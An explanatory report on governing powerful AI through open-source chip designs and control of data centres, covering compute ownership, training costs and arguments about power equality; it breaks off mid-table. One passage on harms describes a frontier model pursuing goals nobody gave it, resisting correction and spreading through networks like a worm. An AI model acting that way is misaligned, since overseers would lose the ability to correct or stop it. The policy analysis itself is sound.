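# Open-Source Hardware and Data-Centre Control as Ways to Govern Powerful AI

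## What are the two proposals, and what do they act on?

Open-source hardware and data-centre control are two proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) through the machines it runs on. Open-source hardware is hardware whose makers publish the design files under a licence that lets anyone study, change, make and sell it. For AI, this would mean publishing the designs of the chips and servers used for the most capable models, so that outsiders could inspect, copy and build them. Data-centre control is any rule or ownership arrangement that determines which large AI data centres may exist, who may use them, and for what. In its mildest form, owners would register their sites. Stronger forms would limit what owners may train there or take the sites into public ownership.

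Supporters of both proposals appeal to power equality, the aim that no person, company or state should use AI to gain unmatched power over others. Open hardware would give more people the means to make AI machines, while data-centre control would restrict what the owners of such machines can do with them.

### From the chip factory to a running model

Firms such as Nvidia design AI chips and a few factories manufacture them. Buyers mount the chips on circuit boards and stack the boards in racks inside data centres. These buildings supply compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) described the AI supercomputers of the time as tens of thousands of chips drawing up to dozens of megawatts. Sites have since grown much larger. The biggest in *Largest AI data centers ranked by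 power capacity, 2026*, by the research group Epoch AI (2026), is the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle. It has about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 on average.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure a site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same compute. The largest single site had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this record has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

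Inside the data centre, a developer trains the model by repeatedly making small adjustments to a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, using huge amounts of text, images or other data. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. NVIDIA (2024) put the training of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ of these operations a second at best, so a single chip would need about 1,200 years. Twenty thousand of them would need three weeks at full speed, and longer in practice. The chips also have to exchange results constantly, and any delay leaves some of them idle, so developers prefer to put them in one place and join them with very fast cables.

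A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time, so the models that qualify keep changing. Sastry and colleagues reported that the compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010. This growth makes it harder for a law to identify frontier models by a fixed compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a legal duty or ban applies. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No publicly known model had reached that figure four months later, when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

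Inference is the use of a trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks. One copy may need only a few dozen chips, by the same paper's estimate, but a popular service needs thousands, and most AI compute goes to inference. Training and inference often take place in the same buildings, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* counts research, training and inference together when it estimates how much compute five leading developers use. Its totals therefore do not show the size of any developer's largest training run.

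Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then run or adapt these open-weights models, and the developer cannot take the copies back. Open weights are separate from open hardware. For example, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B with open weights after training it on Nvidia chips whose designs are secret.

### The layers of open hardware

An AI server is the product of many separate designs, and its makers can publish any of them while keeping the rest closed.

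- The instruction set is the list of commands a processor understands. RISC-V is one that anyone may use free of charge. RISC-V International, the nonprofit organisation that looks after it, compares it to a dictionary and confirms that a company may build a RISC-V processor and keep the source code completely closed.
- RTL, or register-transfer level, is the code that describes a chip's logic before engineers turn it into a physical layout.
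- The physical layout is the map of transistors and wires that the factory reproduces in silicon. Engineers derive it from the RTL with specialised design software, most of it proprietary.
- The process design kit consists of the rules and component files that a chip factory gives designers so that it can manufacture their layout. Many university courses work with kits under non-disclosure agreements, and *Croc* (2026), a paper on teaching chip design, notes that only a limited number of institutions can meet the security requirements.
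- Firmware is the low-level software built into a device. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) describes a security block for data-centre processors, founded by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, with public firmware and RTL. It is one component that a chip designer can place inside an otherwise closed chip.
- The circuit board holds the chips and connects them. Nvidia has given its HGX H100 baseboard design to the Open Compute Project, a body through which companies share data-centre designs.
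- The server rack holds the boards together with their power supply, cooling and cabling. Nvidia contributed the rack design for its GB200 system in 2024, and the one for its successor, Vera Rubin, in October 2026, as IT-Online's *Nvidia opens Vera Rubin architecture to help scale AI factories* (2026) reported.

A company can therefore publish the design of one layer and keep the next secret. The features NVIDIA listed in its GB200 contribution include steel reinforcement, a bar that carries 1,400 amperes, cooling pipes, and the mounting positions for cartridges that hold more than 5,000 copper cables. Another manufacturer could build the cabinet from such files but would still have to buy the processors from NVIDIA.

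A single chip can also depend on both open and closed technology. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (Scheffler, Benz and colleagues, 2025) describes Occamy, a 432-core RISC-V processor from ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna. The RTL code for its logic cores is public. To turn that code into silicon, the team used commercial design software from Synopsys, component cells from Arm, a memory interface from Rambus and a closed manufacturing process at GlobalFoundries.

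Fully open chips exist. *Basilisk* (2025) presents one that can run Linux and was made with open RTL, open design software and an open process design kit. It uses a 130-nanometre manufacturing process, and smaller numbers indicate more advanced generations. The most advanced open kit that Scheffler and colleagues list is for 55 nanometres, while they put Nvidia's B200 on a 4-nanometre-class process at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

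The usual standard for the term, the *Definition* from the Open Source Hardware Association (OSHWA), allows all of this. If a licence covers only part of a design, the documentation must specify which part. Open design tools and readily available components appear only as an ideal. But a licence may not discriminate against any person, group or field of work, and the *Definition* gives nuclear research as an example of such a field. A firm that published an AI chip's design but barred weapons makers from using it therefore could not call the chip open-source hardware.

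### The forms of data-centre control

Data-centre control, by contrast, means deciding who may use machines that already exist or soon will. It has six recurring forms, and most detailed plans combine several.

- Registration and inspection: owners declare their sites and chips, and inspectors check the declarations. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* sets out a scheme in which two rival states move almost all their AI chips into licensed data centres, and each may send auditors to the other's.
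- Customer checks: a company that rents out compute verifies who the customer is and what the job is. In a model described in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, developers would notify a government or international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider would confirm the notification before granting access.
- Caps: the law limits the size of a training run or the amount of compute in one place. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) combines limits in FLOP with chip tracking and restrictions on some research.
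- Bans on building: an authority refuses permits or power connections to new AI data centres above a certain size, for a period or indefinitely.
- Public ownership: a state, or several together, owns the data centres and allocates their use. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union already fund public AI computing, on a far smaller scale than the hyperscalers, the few companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon that own very large fleets of data centres.
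- Emergency shutdown: an operator or authority cuts off a model, or a whole site, once it appears dangerous.

The forms depend on one another. A cap on training is hard to enforce at an undeclared site, and an emergency order works only if the authority can reach the operator. Some plans would do part of this work with hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into or attached to a chip that report on, limit or halt its use.

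### Why hardware attracts regulators

The standard case for governing AI through compute comes from Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and various universities and institutes. They credit T. Hwang with raising the subject in 2018, but later proposals draw on their account. They argue that compute matters greatly to what a model can do, and that no other ingredient of AI has all four of the properties that compute has.

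Compute is detectable because a large AI data centre can cover several football fields and needs building permits, a great deal of electricity and cooling equipment that is visible from above. Epoch AI compiles its rankings partly from satellite images and permit documents, and reckons that about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. These methods can locate the machines but can't show what they compute. Sastry and colleagues also concede that an owner could hide a site underground or inside another industrial plant. They add that detection would be harder if it became practical to train one model across many sites joined by ordinary networks, which is known as decentralised training.

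Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user. Two users also cannot use the same capacity at the same time. States have little control over ideas once they are published, which the paper illustrates with the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute can be measured, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth. Nobody has a good unit for the talent of a research team. The amount of compute is only a rough guide to danger, though, since a small specialised model can also be harmful.

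The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It relies on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and are built only by the Dutch company ASML. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, when the paper appeared. A government that can influence a few firms can therefore influence most of the world's supply. Advocates of open hardware object to this concentration and want to reduce it at the design stage.

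The paper rates compute against the other inputs to training, and against the trained model that comes out:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

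These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and the one for supply chains could change as new manufacturers enter the market. The last column shows why they want rules on training as well as on use. A finished model runs on relatively few chips and thieves can copy its weights, so a regulator who waits until training is finished may not find every copy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board has since repeated the four properties in its case for verification. The researchers agree on the properties but differ widely over which controls, if any, would be desirable.

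### The harms at stake

Advocates of the two proposals hope to prevent five harms, and a measure that reduces one of them can make another worse.

One company or state could gain AI that no rival can match and use it to outcompete, spy on or coerce everyone else. This could happen even if every model worked exactly as its owner intended. Sastry and colleagues count the centralisation of power among the risks of compute governance itself, since whoever controls the data centres also holds a great deal of power.

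Developers could lose control of a frontier model. The model would pursue goals that nobody gave it, and people could not correct or stop it. Sastry and colleagues describe a future model that spreads through computer networks like a worm, and they point out that the loss of control could start inside the company, before any public release.

Misuse by small groups is a different problem, because the model does what its user asks. A criminal gang or terrorist cell might use it to design a pathogen or a computer virus. The group may not need its own large data centre if it can rent access, steal the weights or download an open-weights model.

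A designer, a factory or a government might add a circuit or firmware to a chip without telling the buyer. The addition could leak data or disable the chip. Equipment used to control AI could be compromised in the same way. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects that rival states would have to audit verification hardware and software jointly before they could trust that it contained no backdoors.

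Finally, rival states could race to deploy their most capable systems, each accepting risks it would otherwise refuse for fear that the other would deploy first. The Board warns that militaries could integrate AI into their systems faster and that major powers could confront each other more directly. It sees verification as one of the most important remedies, because a state that can check its rival's claims about training runs has less reason to assume the worst.

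## Who can train a frontier model now, and what keeps others out?

Five American developers probably have access to more compute than any others: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Google, Meta and SpaceX supply their AI divisions from data centres they own, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute they use. The companies that can train a frontier model therefore differ slightly from those that own the hardware, and Epoch AI makes separate estimates for the two groups.

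### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, up from 63% at the start of 2024. A short Epoch AI post about the same database gives about two thirds, but 71% is the better figure because Epoch AI's more detailed page still gave it at the end of November 2026, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives "over 70%". Google holds about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to some 5 million H100 chips. Almost 4 million of those come from TPUs, which Google designs itself, so it depends less on Nvidia than its rivals do.

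Companies rarely publish counts of their chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many each chipmaker has sold, mostly from its revenue and average prices. To divide Nvidia's chips among buyers, Epoch AI uses the share of data-centre revenue that Nvidia reports from the largest cloud companies, usually about half, and financial analysts' estimates of how much each company buys. It then compares the result with the buyers' capital spending. For example, analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a falling part of Meta's capital spending while Meta was expanding in AI, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. It assigns all TPUs to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon and all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers.

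The percentages are more certain for the group than for any single company. They are based on each chip's highest rated speed on 8-bit numbers, so they don't reflect differences in memory and software. They also include some chips that had been sold but not yet installed.

### The shares of the United States, China and the EU

By the same method, Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers. This excludes chips they rent abroad and smuggled chips. The smuggled quantity may be large. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At $30,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion gap would buy roughly 100,000 chips. Chinese companies' recorded holdings are about a million H100-equivalents, so smuggling on this scale would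 still leave their share of the world's compute small.

The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) estimates that the United States has about 75% of AI supercomputing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Its figure for China is three times Epoch AI's, which covers the stock of all leading AI chips rather than supercomputing capacity. Neither source provides a full national inventory, but both put the United States far ahead.

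The EU announced in 2025 that it would at least triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth continues at anything like that rate, the EU could meet its target and still have a smaller share of the world's AI computing power than it has now.

A data centre, its owner and its user can also be in different countries. Epoch AI's list of large data centres includes a site in Portugal used by Microsoft and owned by the British firm Nscale, and a site in the United Arab Emirates for OpenAI, owned by the Emirati company G42. A state may therefore have legal power over only one of the three.

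### Who uses them

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute the five developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
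| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows that the quality of the evidence varies from row to row. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this into a number of chips, using the mix of chip models Nvidia sold each year and the power each model needs. As a check, it divides OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion by rental prices and gets 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

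For Anthropic, the main evidence is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an interest in the comparison, so Epoch AI allows for a larger error. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves cloud customers, but not how much goes to DeepMind. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind's share could be anywhere from a third to two thirds, so it is unclear whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind ranks higher. The estimate of how Meta divides its compute between frontier AI and the systems that choose advertisements is even rougher. The table includes no Chinese developers because Epoch AI has so far covered only American ones.

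The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were operating worldwide at the end of 2025 if chips take three months to install, which would give the five developers 38% of the total. If installation takes six months, 12 million were operating and the developers' share is about half. The rest probably goes to smaller developers, companies running open-weights models, and uses such as video generation, biology and recommending posts on social media.

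This spare capacity is shrinking as a share of the total. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration because the growth rates rest on only a few years of data.

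### Renting as a point of control

A developer that rents its compute can lose it if the data-centre owner declines to extend the contract or disconnects the chips, and a government with authority over the owner can order it to do either. Cloud companies own virtually all the machines that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a government could cut off both developers this way without any new power over the developers themselves. At Google, Meta and SpaceX, the developer and the main data-centre owner belong to the same company, so there is no separate firm between them that could refuse a job or report it.

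A developer with several suppliers depends less on any one of them. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google in 2025 and has since added CoreWeave and SpaceX. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Google and SpaceX both train models that compete with Anthropic's. If one supplier withdrew, Anthropic could move some of its work to the others, but probably not quickly. Epoch AI noted in May that rental prices had risen about 30% this year because supply was tight.

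It can also be hard to tell who the owner is. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the contracts behind the Lake Mariner site. Companies set up by the developer TeraWulf own the buildings. Fluidstack rents them and supplies the capacity to Anthropic, and Google can take over the lease if Fluidstack stops paying. In a related deal, a company created to buy racks of TPUs is doing so with borrowed money and leasing them to Anthropic for five years. Legislators who want to place duties on "the owner" of a data centre would have to specify which of these companies they mean.

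### What one large training run costs

The largest training run of known size produced Grok 4, SpaceXAI's model released in July 2025. The run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI.

1. Suppose that a chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and that 40% of this goes into useful training work. (Engineers call this percentage the utilisation.) Each chip then does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second.
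2. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so each chip contributes about 3.46 × 10²¹ FLOP.
3. Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ by 3.46 × 10²¹ gives about 145,000 chips.
4. At $30,000 each, they cost about $4.3 billion.

The chip speed is close to the H100's rating for 16-bit numbers. The utilisation, the duration and the price are assumptions, and the answer moves a great deal with them:

| Change to the example | Chips needed | Purchase price |
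|---|---|---|
| None | 145,000 | $4.3 billion |
| Utilisation of 35% | 165,000 | $5.0 billion |
| Utilisation of 15% | 386,000 | $11.6 billion |
| 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's speed | 72,000 | $2.2 billion |
| 200 days instead of 100 | 72,000 | $2.2 billion |
| A run of 10²⁷ FLOP | 289,000 | $8.7 billion |

The last row is there because Grok 4 is no longer at the frontier. Leading developers seldom publish their training compute, but informal estimates put the largest models of 2026 at around 10²⁷ FLOP or somewhat more. The compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the frontier moves up by a factor of 2.4 during a 200-day run, so a poorer developer that trained for 200 days to save money would finish behind it.

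Published estimates of training costs are much lower than $4.3 billion. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at $490 million, and Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The main reason is that these estimates count only the chip time a run uses, since the chips can do other work afterwards. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 covers 246 million H100-hours, at about $2 an hour. The worked example uses 347 million chip-hours, which would cost about $690 million at the same price. It needs more hours because it assumes each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, while Epoch AI's numbers imply about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ for Grok 4.

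A newcomer can't count on paying the lower price. Large customers tend to rent for years at a time, as Anthropic does with its TPUs. Epoch AI's estimate for Meta assumes about $1.34 per H100-equivalent hour for long contracts signed in 2025. At that price, renting 145,000 H100-equivalents for five years would cost about $8.5 billion. A company that wanted to train one model and then stop would have to find a provider willing to rent it that many chips for only 100 days.

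Some owners outside the five developers have enough hardware in one place. By the middle of 2026 Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave each had, or were about to finish, at least one site with more than 145,000 H100-equivalents. In China, Alibaba's site at Zhangbei had about 130,000 in January, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 81,000 at Huawei's $6.4 billion site in Inner Mongolia. If these chips performed as rated and did nothing else, Zhangbei could complete the example run in about 111 days and Horinger in about 179. So Chinese companies could probably repeat the largest known run of 2025. They would struggle to match the largest runs possible now, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Horinger at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

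### The other barriers

Besides the final training run, a developer must pay for exploratory and failed experiments, which can cost far more. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies. At OpenAI in 2024, the final runs of released models took 9.6% of the $5 billion spent on compute for research and development. At the much smaller Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. At these proportions, a developer whose only release in a year was the example run would spend roughly $3 billion to $7 billion on research compute.

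Companies that follow the leaders may be able to skip some of this by reading published results or by training on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models to do this. MiniMax's higher percentage fits the idea that followers need fewer experiments, but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. If the idea is right, staying some months behind the frontier, as the best open-weights models do, is much cheaper than reaching it.

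Raising money is easier for established developers than the totals suggest. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and Epoch AI has traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with it. Larger companies made much of this borrowing possible. The chip designer Broadcom agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest protected portion but wanted 8.5% on an unprotected portion that also ranked lower for repayment. A university, a small state or a new company is unlikely to find a supplier that will guarantee its debts on this scale. Established developers' budgets are also growing quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

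Even buyers with money have to wait for compute. The hyperscalers planned nearly $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, but Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that they were still not buying enough to meet demand.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of training a frontier model, but getting enough of it is a serious obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training used 310 gigawatt-hours, which would cost about $22 million at an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than 5% of the cost of the run. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and related equipment, so 145,000 of them would draw about 210 megawatts before cooling. Sites that already have permits and a large grid connection are scarce, which is partly why Anthropic and Fluidstack spread their programme over five sites with several developers.

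A shortage of memory chips is the tightest constraint on Huawei, China's main alternative to Nvidia, and a published processor design would not relieve it. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor to feed it data quickly enough. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. By then Nvidia's chips should also deliver nine times as much compute per gigabyte as Huawei's, up from nearly three times now.

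There is less evidence on networking. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of only 15% to 35% for the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The H800 has the same peak speed but slower memory and slower connections between chips. A drop from 35% to 15% would more than double the number of chips needed in the worked example, so poor connections could be very expensive. But the range is an assumption that doesn't separate the effects of memory and networking.

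Skilled staff are expensive, though it is hard to say how much of a developer's lead they explain. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025, with about $8 billion going to compute and the rest to everything else, including pay and data. Meta spent $15 billion in 2025 on a deal that brought in the chief executive of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Microsoft and Amazon own very large fleets of hardware, but their AI labs appear much less advanced than those of Google and Meta, which suggests that owning hardware is not enough. This is weak evidence for the importance of staff, because Microsoft and Amazon rent out much of their compute and probably give their own labs less of it.

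Of the barriers to entry, data is the hardest to put a cost on. Developers do not usually report data costs separately, and some of this spending is counted as compute because they use existing models to generate training data. A newcomer without a strong model of its own has to buy training data, collect it from people or take it from a competitor's model.

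## Why might wider access to hardware make power more equal?

The case for spreading AI hardware treats the concentration of compute in a few companies as a danger even if those companies behave well. Its supporters write about different things, including medicines, model weights and the history of the personal computer, and none of them sets out the whole argument. Their essays together give roughly this:

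1. AI may become so powerful that whoever controls the best systems can dominate everyone else.
2. What people can do with AI depends on the hardware they can reach.
3. A few companies own most of that hardware, and the cost of a frontier model keeps newcomers out.
4. Nobody can rely on a company or a government to restrain itself once it has unmatched power.
5. Publishing designs and spreading machines would let many more people build, run and examine AI.

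Therefore, wider access to hardware would make power more equal.

Most of the writing defends the claims about domination and self-restraint. The case for open-source hardware also depends on the claim that publishing designs would give more people access to AI, but that claim has much less support.

### Where the argument comes from

Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes the most general argument in *I support it only if it's open source* (2025). People often oppose a new technology because they expect only the rich to get it. He suggests that they support it only if it is open source. Competitors could then sell it more cheaply, because they would not have to pay to invent it again, and people in any country could become producers as well as customers. Outsiders could check that a product is what its maker claims. The maker also couldn't disable it later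 by removing features remotely or going bankrupt.

Buterin's examples are life-extending drugs, genetic enhancement, space travel and smart cars. They do not include AI chips. He also names superintelligent AI as one of the few technologies he would not gladly push forward, along with weapons and gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. Using his essay to defend open hardware for frontier AI therefore extends it to something close to one of his exceptions.

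In *Balance of Power*, published in December 2025, Buterin argues that economies of scale favour the largest actor, but that large organisations used to be held back by their inefficiency and by losing knowledge as employees changed jobs and rivals took products apart. Automation now reduces the inefficiency, and companies can sell products that customers can use but cannot inspect or change. Buterin therefore goes beyond a voluntary norm and wants governments to mandate diffusion, the spread of know-how from the leaders to everyone else. His examples include the EU's rule on a common charging socket and bans on non-compete agreements.

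Vitalik Buterin had already taken a similar position on software by advocating copyleft licences, as The Block's *Ethereum co-creator Vitalik Buterin advocates for 'copyleft' software publishing* (2025) reported. These licences require developers who release a modified version to publish it on the same terms. A copyleft licence for AI chips would have a large gap, because this duty usually begins only when somebody distributes the product. A hyperscaler that improved an open chip and kept every copy in its own data centres might not have to publish its changes.

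Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argues that restricting access to AI models would leave the technology with the richest and the least scrupulous. He wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) in response to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for frontier developers. In his view, nobody can guarantee that a model will never do harm, because it is a general-purpose tool. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to keep the public away from the model itself and allow them only a narrow service, such as ChatGPT. The developer's staff keep the full model, which they can retrain for new tasks and study from the inside. Everyone else who wants power then has a strong reason to steal the weights, take a job at an organisation that has them, or train a model of their own. Howard warns of a return to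 a feudal state in which an elite few own the compute.

Howard put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $100 million and pointed out that the smallest company on a list of the world's 2,000 largest had $7 billion in annual revenue, so training the model would have taken 1.4% of that company's revenue for a year. Epoch AI estimates that the chip time for Grok 4 cost $490 million, which would take 7%, and buying the 145,000 chips in the earlier example would take about 61%. Far fewer organisations can now get around a restriction by training their own model than Howard supposed. Compute has therefore become more concentrated, as he feared, but this happened because training runs grew rather than because governments issued licences.

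Boaz Barak is a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI. His blog post *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026) compares today's AI systems with the IBM mainframes of the 1960s. Hobbyists in California wanted small, cheap computers that would free people from mainframes, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer. AI is developing in the opposite direction. According to scaling laws, models improve as developers add compute and data, so developers build ever larger data centres. Barak worries that the few parties able to afford them could capture all the economic value, or that people could hand control to the AI itself. He writes that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence" and wants checks and balances like those of the US constitution.

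Barak's account of how personal computers spread raises a problem for proposals to publish chip designs, though he makes no such proposal himself. Personal computers spread because a useful machine could fit on a desk, whereas training a frontier model takes a very large data centre, whoever designed the chips.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) argues that an institution that controls access to the frontier can begin to see itself as the technology's governor and assume that decisions about access are its own to make. He therefore does not consider good intentions enough, though some of the companies that own or rent these data centres may have them. He proposes open science instead, in which many people take part in the research and no single body controls entry.

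### Three meanings of "equal"

These writers want different kinds of equality, and it is possible to achieve one without the others.

Equal use means that everyone can run models of about the same quality. This takes the least hardware, since one copy of a frontier model may need only a few dozen chips, which people can rent. The founders of Gonka, a network that pools processors from many owners, argue in Fortune (2026) that such a network would make the hyperscalers "optional", though they have a commercial interest in that conclusion. They designed Gonka for inference, so its success would not by itself let anyone train a frontier model.

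Equal capacity to train means that many independent groups can each make a frontier model. It is by far the most expensive of the three, because each group needs at least a hundred thousand chips, along with the staff, data and electricity to use them.

Equal ability to check or veto means the people a powerful system affects can find out what its owner is doing and can stop it. This may not require chips, since a court or parliament can halt a project without owning a data centre. By contrast, ten states that each had a frontier-scale data centre would have equal capacity to train but might have no way to stop one another.

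Open weights can give people equal use of AI models without equal capacity to train them. This would provide most of what Howard argues for, but only while some capable developers keep publishing their models. If they all stopped, everyone who couldn't train a model would be left with ageing ones. *Balance of Power* calls for mandates partly because sharing that depends on goodwill can end.

| Argument | Equality it needs | What more hardware would contribute |
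|---|---|---|
| *I support it only if it's open source* | Use, and the chance to be a producer | Cheaper machines and more makers |
| *Balance of Power* | Capacity to train, so that followers can catch up | Somewhere to apply the know-how that spreads |
| Howard | Use of the full model, not just a service | Enough chips to run and adapt published weights |
| Barak | Ability to check or veto | Rivals to the largest owners, but no veto over them |
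| Konwinski | A share in decisions about access | Machines for researchers outside the leading companies |
| Gonka's founders | Use | An alternative to renting from hyperscalers |

Wider access to hardware contributes least to the ability to check power. In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders worry that public attention to data centres obscures the political and financial influence of AI companies. Giving more people chips would not necessarily reduce that influence. Some vetoes don't involve spreading hardware either. Buterin's emergency pause, for instance, would give several international bodies joint power over existing machines.

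### A free design still leaves scarce machines

Any number of people can use a chip design at once, but only one of them can use a given chip at full capacity. Critics therefore doubt that free designs would make power much more equal, since the rich would still have more chips.

Suppose that publishing a design cut the price of a chip from $30,000 to $10,000. A buyer with $2 billion could afford 200,000 chips instead of about 67,000, and a buyer with $50 billion could afford 5 million instead of about 1.67 million. The richer buyer could still afford 25 times as many chips, because it has 25 times the budget and both pay the same price, but the gap between them would triple from about 1.6 million chips to 4.8 million.

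In his essay on open source, Buterin accepts that people would still have to pay for each physical item, but argues that proprietary goods are often expensive because the cost of developing them keeps competitors out, while another unit is cheap to make. He thinks this is clearly true of medicines. It is less clearly true of AI chips, which need advanced factories and scarce memory. If the factories were already full, a free design might not lower the price, because buyers would still be competing for the same number of chips.

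In this example, the buyer with $2 billion could not attempt the earlier 145,000-chip training run at the old price but could at the new one. Cheaper chips can therefore make power more equal when a fixed amount of compute is enough to do something important, such as running a good medical model or studying a dangerous one, because more people can afford that amount. They do not make power more equal where the outcome depends on having more compute than a rival.

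Many uses of AI are competitive. Open weights give everyone a model of the same quality, but the amount of work it does for them still depends on how many chips they have. If one copy of the model needs 30 chips, an owner of 300 chips can run ten copies and an owner of 300,000 can run ten thousand. If the copies do research, write software or trade on markets, the owner with more chips gets far more work done.

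Publishing a chip's design could also weaken the designer's power over its customers. A company with a proprietary chip can decide who may buy it and at what price. If the design files were public, another manufacturer could make the chip and sell it to customers the company had refused. Customers would then depend less on the designer, even if each one's share of the world's chips stayed the same.

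### A small lead may grow

A follower that receives the leader's technology after a delay may be slightly or hopelessly behind, depending on how fast the technology is improving. Buterin discussed this in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. Exponential growth keeps the ratio of power between leader and follower the same, but super-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, widens a small lead.

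If both parties follow the same path and the follower is *L* months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 2 to the power *L*/*T*, where *T* is the current doubling time in months. For a constant delay of six months:

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
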